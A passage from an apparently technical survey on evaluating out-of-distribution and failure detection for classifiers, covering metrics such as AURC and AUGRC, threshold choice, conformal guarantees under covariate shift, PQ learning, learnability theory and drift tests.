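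Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can both reach an AUROC of 1 when one leaves a wide gap between typical and unusual inputs and the other almost none. The wide gap makes it much easier to place a threshold that still works on new data. Their alternative, AUTC, plots both kinds of mistake against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves. For scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more unusual inputs, the result simplifies to:

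AUTC = (1 + m_accept − m_reject) / 2

Here m_accept and m_reject are the average scores of the inputs that should be accepted and rejected, and a lower AUTC is better. AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages. Stretching the scale of the scores changes AUTC, even though no decision changes if the threshold moves with them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity.

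Their practical advice that a tester should use one threshold for all OOD datasets is easier to accept, because a deployed system has only one. The threshold stays the same across datasets when the positives are the inputs to accept, as here, whereas a threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs differs from dataset to dataset.

### Which 95% to keep

Tests that keep 95% of inputs differ in which inputs they count. Most out-of-distribution tests set the threshold to keep 95% of all ordinary in-distribution inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao, whose framework requires detectors to reject the classifier's errors, set it to keep 95% of the ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right.

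Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly. A threshold that keeps 95% of all the photographs rejects 50, perhaps 40 with wrong predictions and 10 with correct ones, so it keeps 98.7% of the correct predictions. If the target is instead to keep 95% of the correct predictions, the tester can raise the threshold until it rejects 38 of them, which will also catch more errors and more inputs from new classes.

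Averly and Chao compared the two thresholds on a ResNet-50 with eight datasets of new classes. When they based the threshold on the correctly classified inputs, the false positive rate on new classes fell for all five detectors. It fell most for MSP, which reached about the same level as the newer methods. So some of MSP's apparent weakness at detecting new classes came from the other threshold, which made it keep photographs the classifier had mislabelled.

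The stricter threshold rejects more ordinary inputs. Averly and Chao report that the model misclassifies most of these extra inputs, so rejecting them helps catch failures. It is a drawback for someone who wants to reject only new classes. In the example above, A keeps 95% of all unshifted inputs and B keeps 95% of the correctly classified ones, so a paper could describe either as working "at 95% retention".

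### F1

The value of an F1 score depends on which inputs count as positives. Averly and Chao count correct predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* uses the opposite convention and counts errors as the positives. The choice can reverse a ranking. In the two-detector example:

| Positives | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, which the detector should accept | 0.77 | 0.83 |
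| Errors, which the detector should reject | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Both rows describe the same decisions. F1 excludes true negatives, so F1 in the first row does not directly count rejected errors, and F1 in the second does not directly count accepted correct predictions.

### Risk-coverage curves and AURC

A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off. The tester sorts the inputs from most to least trusted, accepts them one at a time, and plots the error rate among the accepted inputs against the share accepted, called coverage. A good detector keeps the curve low until coverage is high. At full coverage, the curve reaches the classifier's overall error rate regardless of the detector.

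AURC, the area under this curve, reduces it to one number. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses the version for a finite test set of N inputs:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ, where Rₖ is the share of errors among the k most trusted inputs

A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Real users don't pick a coverage that way. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection policy that was better at coverages of 50–70% but worse at 80%. Its AURC looked favourable, but it would have been the wrong choice for a clinic that needed to answer 80% of cases.

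### Jaeger and colleagues' requirements

The strongest case for AURC came from Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They observed that four research fields, including OOD detection and selective classification, all claimed to prevent unnoticed errors but tested their methods separately. They set three requirements for a common test:

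- It should use a single measure that applies to any confidence score and takes into account the score's effect on the classifier.
- It should cover many realistic sources of failure, including finely graded covariate shifts.
- If there is a classifier, the test should ask whether the detector finds that classifier's errors, not whether it finds "outliers".

The first requirement rules out AUROC as the main measure. Some methods retrain or alter the classifier, which changes the set of errors to detect. A method that damages the classifier may raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate whether a prediction is right. On CIFAR-100, it detected errors with a higher AUROC than a method that averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each.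 But averaging made the classifier more accurate and gave a better (lower) AURC, 0.067 against 0.073.

They then compared confidence scores from all four fields on six datasets, with several kinds of shift. The table shows AURC for two scores on a vision transformer in the CIFAR-100 tests. The results for corrupted photographs are averages over five levels of severity.

| Test inputs | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
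|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen kinds of object within known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from a small version of ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on only two of the three sets of new classes. No published method in the study beat the softmax baselines over the full range of failures. OOD detection methods did best mainly on new classes from a very different context, and the softmax baselines clearly beat them under covariate shift. The later ImageNet-OOD results are consistent with these findings.

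When testing on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove misclassified ordinary inputs so that the result reflects only the new classes. This is a compromise with their third requirement, and a good result then gives little information about errors on ordinary inputs, which they measure separately.

They also found that rounding error can put MSP at a disadvantage. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1, so MSP can no longer rank those inputs. On CIFAR-10, MSP separated a vision transformer's correct and wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.859 using the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.949 using 64-bit numbers. This effect may partly explain why older comparisons found MSP weak on such networks.

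### AUGRC, the corrected area

Two years later, Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert were among the researchers who argued against the measure they had recommended. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. An error at rank t is part of every accepted set from size t upwards, and it contributes 1/k to the selective risk of a set of size k. Its total contribution to AURC is:

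(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ (1/N) · ln(N/t)

*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) derives the same logarithmic weight in a general form. The weight grows without limit as an input approaches the top of the ranking.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than accepted inputs. In the earlier example, generalised risk is 12.8% for detector A and 20.0% for detector B. The area under the generalised risk curve is called AUGRC. An error at rank t now contributes (N − t + 1)/N², which decreases linearly with t.

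Ten predictions with two errors are enough to show the difference. Rank 1 is the most trusted.

| Ranks of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.110 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.44 | 0.174 | 0.120 |

The first two rankings are equally good by AUROC, but one has twice the AURC of the other. The third is worse than the first by AUROC, yet its AURC is over 40% lower. AUGRC agrees with AUROC in all three cases because accuracy is the same. For a large test set and a classifier with accuracy a, the relation is:

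AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

AUROC here measures how well the score separates correct predictions from errors. The first term shrinks as the detector improves, and only the second remains when the detector is perfect. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, which Traub and colleagues show is not true of AURC. The formula can also be used to compare classifiers in cases like ConfidNet's. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.0095, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0060. The second classifier lets fewer errors through on average, although its errors are harder to detect.

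When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the score with higher accuracy and better ranking of failures had the worse AURC because of a handful of confident failures, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore partly measure mistakes in the test labels. The main finding of the 2022 study still held, since no method consistently beat MSP on AUGRC either.

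Whether AURC's extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the use. If a hospital will automate only the 10% of cases in which the model is most confident, only errors in those cases matter, and AUGRC may understate them. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area under the curve when some coverages are irrelevant. Neither AURC nor AUGRC, in its usual form, distinguishes minor errors from serious ones. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that AURC and a measure that accounts for consequences can rank two systems in opposite orders. AUGRC can use a graded loss in place of right and wrong, but someone then has to specify how serious each error is.

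### Scoring OOD detection and failure detection together

When a test contains both ordinary errors and new classes, a single score has to detect both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes two scores, one for whether an input is in-distribution and one for whether the prediction is right. The system accepts an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The paper extends F1 and AURC to this setting as DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for "double scoring".

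DS-F1 is the highest F1 score over all pairs of thresholds (τ₁, τ₂). Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are both ID and correctly classified. Recall is the number of such inputs divided by the total number of ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong.

DS-F1 also depends on the classifier's accuracy because of how it defines recall. With a classifier that is 77.3% accurate, even a perfect detector would score only 0.87.

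Like AURC, DS-AURC averages selective risk over all coverage levels. Because many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, it uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level. It counts every accepted OOD input as an error and defines coverage as the share of ID inputs accepted, not the share of all inputs.

Two scores can never do worse than one on these measures, because setting either threshold low enough switches that score off. The definitions therefore partly guarantee the better results for double scoring, so the size of the gain is more informative. In the following two examples, a second score helped more on far-OOD inputs, where the new classes look very different from the training classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the best partner for MSP raised DS-F1 from 0.674 to 0.677 on near-OOD inputs and from 0.570 to 0.592 on far-OOD inputs. For an ImageNet-1K classifier, adding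 Mahalanobis distance lowered DS-AURC from 0.241 to 0.226 on near-OOD inputs and from 0.098 to 0.077 on far-OOD inputs.

Both measures also assume that the tester already knows the best thresholds. In one experiment with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the researchers chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then tested them on MNIST digits. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

| Thresholds chosen on | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
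|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data with CIFAR-10 | 0.244 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| The test data | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

With realistic thresholds, using both scores still improved performance by 0.011 over ReAct alone. Not knowing what the OOD inputs would look like worsened performance by 0.059, about five times as much.

These tests contain ordinary ID images and images of new classes, but no covariate-shifted images of known classes. If a tester added blurred photographs of dogs and labelled them OOD, the measures would count every accepted photograph as an error, even when the classifier correctly answered "dog". The tester would first have to decide whether the blurred photographs should count as ID or OOD.

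### Choosing a threshold without knowing the threat

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* studies this problem directly. It combines three image datasets, two networks and four detectors with nine threats, in the same mix of new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks that Guérin and colleagues used. The detector's task is to reject the network's errors. For each of the 216 combinations, the researchers chose a threshold using one of four tuning sets:

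- ordinary data only
- ordinary data and examples of the threat in the test
- ordinary data and the eight other threats
- ordinary data and all nine threats

They first chose the threshold with the highest F1, counting errors as positives. In 116 of 864 runs, that threshold rejected every input in the test. This can happen when errors are common, as in the heavily shifted group from the earlier example, which contains 800 errors among 1,000 inputs. Rejecting that whole group gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Detector B, which catches half the errors and rejects only ten correct predictions, has an F1 of 0.66. Rejecting the whole group may be sensible, but a threshold that strict also rejects the unshifted inputs.

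One remedy was to balance the tuning set by repeating the rarer kind of example. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct predictions accepted)

A detector that rejects every input has a g-mean of zero. Using balanced F1 led to more cautious detectors that caught more errors, while using g-mean led to fewer needless rejections.

Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat in the test. When that threat was missing, adding the eight other threats did not help. Tuning on ordinary data with g-mean gave better g-mean results than tuning on ordinary data plus the other threats with balanced F1, and the two did not differ significantly on F1. The researchers think such varied threats spread out the scores of both correct and wrong predictions, which pulls the threshold away from the right place for any one threat.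 They suggest a narrower choice of related threats might work better, but did not test this.

The usual rule of keeping 95% of correct predictions scored lower on both F1 and g-mean than tuning for g-mean, because it caught fewer errors. However, g-mean is not the right target for every system, because it gives equal weight to the share of correct predictions kept and the share of errors caught, regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, detector A has a g-mean of 0.72 and detector B has 0.69, but B is the better choice whenever a missed error is less than 2.6 times as bad as a rejection.

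Detectors can have other parameters to tune besides the threshold. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, point out that researchers often tune these on an OOD dataset chosen ad hoc, which may not resemble the inputs that later cause problems. They propose a tuning method that needs only the network's training data. It outperformed simpler alternatives for detectors with many parameters and did about as well for those with few.

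Another approach starts from the harm that users will tolerate. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, studied models that outline tumours on scans. A clinician sets the minimum acceptable quality of an outline and a risk tolerance, and the procedure finds the threshold that accepts the most good outlines without review within that tolerance. They note that a clinic would want to know how many outlines it can use without review if it tolerates 5% failures, and that AURC cannot show this.

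In one example with a 5% tolerance, the model produced acceptable outlines without review for at least 27% of scans and sent at most 68% to an expert. Rimez and colleagues' formula limits poor outlines to 5% of all scans, as generalised risk does, although they describe the result as fewer than 5% of automated outlines being poor. Under the formula, as many as 5 in 32 automated outlines, or about 16%, could be poor. On pancreas scans, most models could not automate a share of good outlines larger than the tolerated share of poor ones. The best method depended on both the quality standard and the tolerance. The calculation assumes that future scans resemble those in the test.

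## What can be guaranteed when inputs have shifted?

Most ways of setting a threshold assume that future inputs will resemble the data used to set it. Statistical theory shows what this assumption guarantees and what can replace it. Some of the resulting guarantees limit how many typical inputs a detector rejects, while others also limit how many wrong predictions it accepts.

### Conformal p-values

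Conformal methods turn any detector's score into a p-value by ranking it. The engineer sets aside n typical inputs that played no part in training the detector, called the calibration set, and computes their scores. In this section, a higher score means a more unusual input. A new input with score V then receives:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ V) / (n + 1)

Suppose three of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04, so a detector that rejects inputs with p ≤ 0.05 rejects this one.

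The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the inputs would not change their joint probability. If the new input is typical, its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). The detector rejects an input whose score is among the top five, so it rejects a typical input with a probability of exactly 5%. This holds for any kind of data and any score. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, because it covers only false alarms, not missed outliers.

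The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, roughly one set in ten produces a detector that rejects more than 8% of typical inputs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) therefore constructs stricter p-values that remain valid for the particular calibration set used.

Testing many inputs can also produce more false alarms than correct detections. If a batch of 1,000 contains 20 outliers, a 5% cut-off rejects about 49 typical inputs, so about 71% of the rejections are false alarms even if the detector catches every outlier. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the rejected inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level α. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and rejects the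 k inputs with the smallest p-values.

The standard proof for this procedure assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the FDR under this dependence, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main difficulty. The calibration set must also be large enough. To reject 20 of 1,000 inputs at an FDR of 10%, their p-values must be 0.002 or lower, which requires at least 499 calibration inputs because p is never below 1/(n + 1). The FDR is only an average, so *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false alarms in a batch.

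### How covariate shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose an engineer calibrates a roadside camera's detector on 900 daytime and 100 night-time images. The cut-off rejects 9 of the daytime images (1%) and 41 of the night-time images (41%), or 5% of all the images. As winter approaches, the share of night-time images gradually rises from 10% to 50%. Each kind of image looks the same as before, but the detector now rejects 21% of typical images instead of 5%. In the earlier bell-curve example, the share rejected also rises as the mean rises.

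Whether these extra rejections are mistakes depends on whether the detector should accept covariate-shifted inputs. If it should reject them, the guarantee still holds, because it covers only inputs from the calibration distribution. If it should accept them, the false alarm rate is four times the guaranteed rate.

### Weighting the calibration set

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction for prediction sets, which are sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Each calibration input receives a weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of the calibration inputs and q the density of the new ones. The same weights can correct a p-value:

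p-value = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs with score ≥ V] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)]

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula. In the camera example, each night-time image has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime image a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted share of calibration images above the old cut-off is 21%, the same as the new false alarm rate, so the engineer can see that the cut-off is too low and raise it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the cut-off rises when the shift makes difficult inputs more common and falls when it makes easy ones more common.

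With the correct weights, the false alarm guarantee holds again for typical inputs from the new distribution. The price is a less reliable cut-off, because a few calibration inputs now carry most of the weight. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the camera, 1,000 calibration images are worth about 360. In the bell-curve example, where the mean moves from 0 to μ, the effective share is about exp(−μ²) for a large calibration set:

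| Mean of the new inputs | Effective size of 10,000 calibration inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1 |

With a mean of 3, the guarantee still holds but has little practical value. A new input at 5 has a weight of about 36,300. If the calibration weights add up to their expected total of 10,000, its p-value is at least 0.78 however unusual its score. The test therefore never rejects inputs in this region, which is why it raises no false alarms there.

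Many small changes can together have the same effect as one large one. For the brightened pictures described earlier, in which all 3,072 numbers rise a little, the effective share of the calibration set is about exp(−31), or less than one part in a trillion. Weighting is therefore more practical for a few summary features than for raw pixels.

The rule of thumb and a worst-case bound can differ a lot. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else, so the region contains about 0.05% of the calibration inputs and 1% of the new ones. By the rule of thumb, the calibration set's effective size is about four-fifths of its actual size. A bound that depends on the largest weight divides the actual size by about 21. The paper therefore studies how to cap the largest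 weights while still guaranteeing coverage.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate

Engineers rarely know q(x)/p(x), but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new, unlabelled ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, an input with probability g of being new gets a weight of g/(1 − g). When the two groups barely overlap, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where a small error in g can change the weight by a large factor. A probability of 0.999 gives a weight of 999, while 0.9999 gives 9,999. The result then depends on the few calibration inputs that resemble the new ones, and there may be too few of them to check the estimate.

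Weighting cannot work if the calibration data and the inputs that occur in use do not overlap at all. The coverage theorem, as stated in *KMM-CP* (2026), requires that any kind of input that occurs in use can also occur in the calibration data. An engineer who calibrates only on sharp photographs cannot reweight them to represent badly blurred ones. Collecting a few blurred photographs for calibration would help more than estimating the weights better.

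Outlier detection adds a difficulty that doesn't arise for prediction sets. The density q should describe typical new inputs, but the unlabelled pool may also contain the outliers the detector is supposed to find. If foxes begin to appear among the dogs, a classifier trained on the whole pool will associate fox-like features with the new distribution. Fox-like calibration inputs then gain weight, and the detector becomes less likely to reject foxes.

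### Unusual relationships between variables

An input can have an ordinary value for each variable but an unusual combination of values. For example, 500 bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8:00 but strange at 3:00. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for finding such cases by testing whether a value W follows its usual distribution given the context X.

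The method uses both the calibration data and the new batch to estimate how extreme each score is among inputs with similar contexts, giving less weight to likely novelties. It then ranks the result against the calibration set, as an ordinary conformal p-value does. On bicycle rental data with artificial novelties, one version found 57% of them, compared with 26% for ordinary conformal p-values, and both kept the FDR below the target.

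The proof that the FDR stays below its target requires X to have the same distribution in the calibration data and the new batch. Wu and colleagues also simulated cases where the distributions differed. In the calibration data, the context variable had mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting the mean or increasing the variance in the new batch did not raise the FDR. Reducing the variance tended to push the FDR above its target, although it stayed close to the target even when the variance was halved.

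The simulation's design may explain this pattern. The noise in W had a standard deviation of 5/(1 + |X|), so it was greatest when X was near zero. Reducing the variance of X moves more inputs into this noisy region, where ordinary values look more extreme, while shifting the mean or increasing the variance moves inputs away from it. If the noise increased with |X| instead, the shifts that were harmless here could raise the FDR. The simulation therefore suggests that some covariate shift is tolerable, but it doesn't establish that shifts in the mean are generally safe.

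### PQ learning

Conformal tests limit false alarms but not the number of wrong predictions that a system accepts. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework that limits both, called PQ learning after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to use h, and the system rejects everything outside S.

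Q can be any distribution, but the correct label for a given input must stay the same, as in covariate shift. The basic theorem covers tasks with two labels and assumes that some classifier in a known family C is always right. The complexity of C is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For classifiers that separate inputs with k features by a straight boundary, d is k + 1.

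Let rej_P be the share of training-like inputs that the system rejects, and err_Q the share of all test inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. The main theorem states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random samples:

rej_P ≤ ε* and err_Q ≤ 2ε*, where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

The theorem means that, with enough data, the system rejects few inputs of the kind it trained on, and accepts and misclassifies few of the new ones, however different they are. This requires a lot of data. With nine features (d = 10), a million inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits rejections on P to 3.4% and accepted errors on Q to 6.8%. With 10,000 inputs from each, the limits are 29% and 57%. Neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the theorem usually gives no useful limit.

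#### How the algorithm works

Rejectron first trains h on the labelled data. It then searches C for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every test input on which the two disagree, because the training data can't show which is right. It repeats the search until no classifier in C that agrees with h on the training inputs disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected.

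The limit on errors follows from this stopping rule. The true labelling rule belongs to C and agrees with h on the training data. If h misclassified more than a fraction ε of the test inputs and Rejectron still accepted them, the true rule would be one of the classifiers that Rejectron searches for, so the search would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so standard learning theory implies that it rejects few new inputs from P.

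The unlabelled test inputs are essential. An adversary who finds one picture that h misclassifies can submit thousands of nearly identical copies. Each copy may look normal, but the cluster is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with a classifier for handwritten lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, a method that decides what to reject without using test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% on the inputs it accepted from a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, but it failed on repeated copies of misclassified letters. A simple form of PQ learning, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, worked in both cases at a suitable threshold.

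#### How many shifted inputs the system may reject

No useful limit on rejections can hold for every Q, because sometimes the system should reject almost everything. Goldwasser and colleagues instead relate the two rejection rates:

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the bell-curve example, it is 0.20 for a mean of 0.5 and 0.87 for a mean of 3. Therefore, if the system rejects 1% of training-like inputs, it rejects at most 21% of the mildly shifted inputs and at most 88% of the heavily shifted ones.

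The distance can be large even when the shift is harmless. It is 0.99 for the slightly brightened pictures, so the theorem does not rule out the system rejecting nearly all of them, even if h labelled every one correctly. A second inequality is more informative where the distributions overlap. Inputs at most Λ times as common under Q as under P add at most Λ · rej_P to the rejection rate on Q.

Like generalised risk, err_Q is the share of all test inputs that the system accepts and misclassifies. If the system rejects 90% of inputs and err_Q is 5%, it misclassifies half of the inputs it accepts.

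The guarantees weaken when no classifier in C is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that rej_P and err_Q will both be below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%. New classes are outside the framework, since no classifier in C can label them correctly.

### Tolerant algorithms

Rejectron relies on finding the best classifier in C for any set of labelled data, which can be extremely slow. For linear classifiers and Gaussian training data, earlier PQ algorithms had running times exponential in a power of the number of features. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives algorithms that run in polynomial time for a fixed error target, although the exponent grows as the target becomes stricter.

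One method removes suspicious parts of the test data. It looks for a polynomial of the input features whose average square is much larger on the test data than on the training data. It then rejects the region where this polynomial is largest, because most of the points there must come from the shift, and repeats the process until no such polynomial remains. A polynomial fitted to the training labels then also works on the remaining test data.

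When no classifier is perfect, the limit on accepted errors is proportional to λ/η plus a small term. Here η is the permitted rejection rate for training-like inputs, and λ is the lowest combined error on the training and test distributions that any single classifier in the family achieves. Halving η therefore doubles the main part of the limit.

Goel and colleagues also studied a simpler rule, under which the system accepts or rejects the whole test set. Earlier algorithms of this type could reject a test set after a tiny shift. A tolerant algorithm must accept whenever the total variation distance is at most a chosen value θ, and its error on any test set it accepts must stay within a stated limit. In their general result, this limit is a constant times λ, plus 2θ and a small term. If a population changes gradually and the system tests each day's inputs as a batch, it must accept the early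 batches, while the distance is at most θ. It may reject later batches, but it can still accept them if its error stays within the limit.

These algorithms work with any test inputs, but the training inputs must come from a bell-shaped distribution or another simple one, such as random strings of ones and minus ones. They cover only certain classifiers, namely straight boundaries, combinations of these, decision trees and logical formulas. They don't cover neural networks trained on photographs, because photographs don't follow such a simple distribution and neural networks aren't among these classifiers.

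### Why out-of-distribution detection is not always learnable

PQ learning requires unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. Most detectors must work without them and also reject unknown classes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending their 2022 conference paper) examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on in-distribution (ID) data, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its family as the data grow. The same algorithm must achieve this for every combination of ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions under consideration.

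Let R_in be the error rate on known classes, R_out the share of new-class inputs that the detector accepts, and α the unknown share of new-class inputs in use. The overall error is (1 − α)R_in + αR_out. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be learnable only if:

min[(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

Each minimum is taken over all detectors in the family. The condition requires that a single detector can come as close as desired to the best possible performance on known and new classes at the same time. Overlap between the two distributions can make this impossible.

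Suppose a model was trained on violins but not violas, and photographs of the two are identical, so the detector always receives the same picture. Always accepting it gives R_in = 0, and always rejecting it gives R_out = 0, so the right side of the equation is 0. No rule achieves both, and the left side is the smaller of α and 1 − α.

More data would not help, because the training data contain only violins and give no information about α. Let r be the probability that the trained detector rejects the picture. If 10% of inputs are violas, the best rule always accepts and has an error of 0.1, and the detector's error is 0.8r higher. If 90% are violas, the best rule always rejects, and the detector's error is 0.8(1 − r) higher than that rule's. These two differences add up to 0.8, so at least one is 0.4 or more.

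AUROC doesn't depend on α, but overlap between known inputs and the new class can still prevent learning. Suppose known inputs are equally likely to be picture A or picture B, and the new class always looks like one of the two. If it looks like A, the best detector ranks A as less typical and has an AUROC of 0.75, but that detector's AUROC is only 0.25 if the new class looks like B. Training on known inputs alone gives no information about which ranking is correct.

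Detectors can still be useful under overlap despite these results. An engineer can choose a retention rate of 95% and measure how many known new classes the detector catches. The theorems rule out a detector that is close to the best for every possible mix or every possible new class. They also assume that known classes look the same in training and in use, so they do not directly cover blurred dogs that the detector should accept. If a tester counts slightly blurred dogs as OOD, however, the overlap problem applies to them too.

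### When learning is possible

Fang and colleagues proved that even when the known and new classes don't overlap, detection is not learnable across all such distributions if the detectors have a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many inputs. Such a family of detectors can't draw every possible boundary, so the new class may lie among the known inputs in a pattern that no detector in the family can separate. Ordinary neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension.

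For fully connected networks, detection across all non-overlapping distributions is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital pictures meet the first condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10, so a guarantee that depends on the number of possible inputs is unlikely to help in practice.

Other conditions restrict the distributions instead. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, learning is possible exactly when the family of distributions is "compatible". A family is compatible if, for each ID distribution, some detector performs almost as well as possible both on the known classes and on every OOD distribution that can occur with that ID distribution.

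The most concrete positive result is for far-OOD inputs. The nearest-neighbour detector described earlier approaches the best possible performance as the training data grow, provided that every OOD input is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible ID input, the input space is closed and bounded, and the known classes are learnable. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the known classes.

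A later paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every distribution considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the distribution. The paper provides algorithms for the cases in which detection is learnable but, like earlier work, concludes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the distributions overlap.

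The far-OOD condition is especially hard to meet when severity changes gradually. Suppose a detector must accept the photographs in an increasingly blurred series up to some point and reject the rest. If the steps in blur are small enough, the last photograph it should accept and the first it should reject are less than τ apart. A tester can restore the gap by leaving the middle of the series out of the test, but a deployed detector would still receive those photographs.

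## How can outliers be detected while inputs drift over time?

When a camera lens clouds a little each week, every photograph resembles those from the day before. A detector that scores one photograph at a time may reject barely more of them than usual. In the earlier bell-curve example, a shift of half a standard deviation raised the share of rejected inputs only from 5% to 7.9%, but averaging 36 inputs was enough to reveal the shift. Each input provides little evidence of slow drift, so a system has to pool many inputs to detect it. Pooling can show that the group has shifted, but it doesn't identify which inputs are outliers.

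### Tests on groups of inputs

A two-sample test compares two sets of data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw photographs, each of which contains thousands of numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) therefore compared several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. Using the softmax probabilities that the deployed classifier already produces worked best overall.

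For each of the K classes, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the old and new values of that class's probability. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

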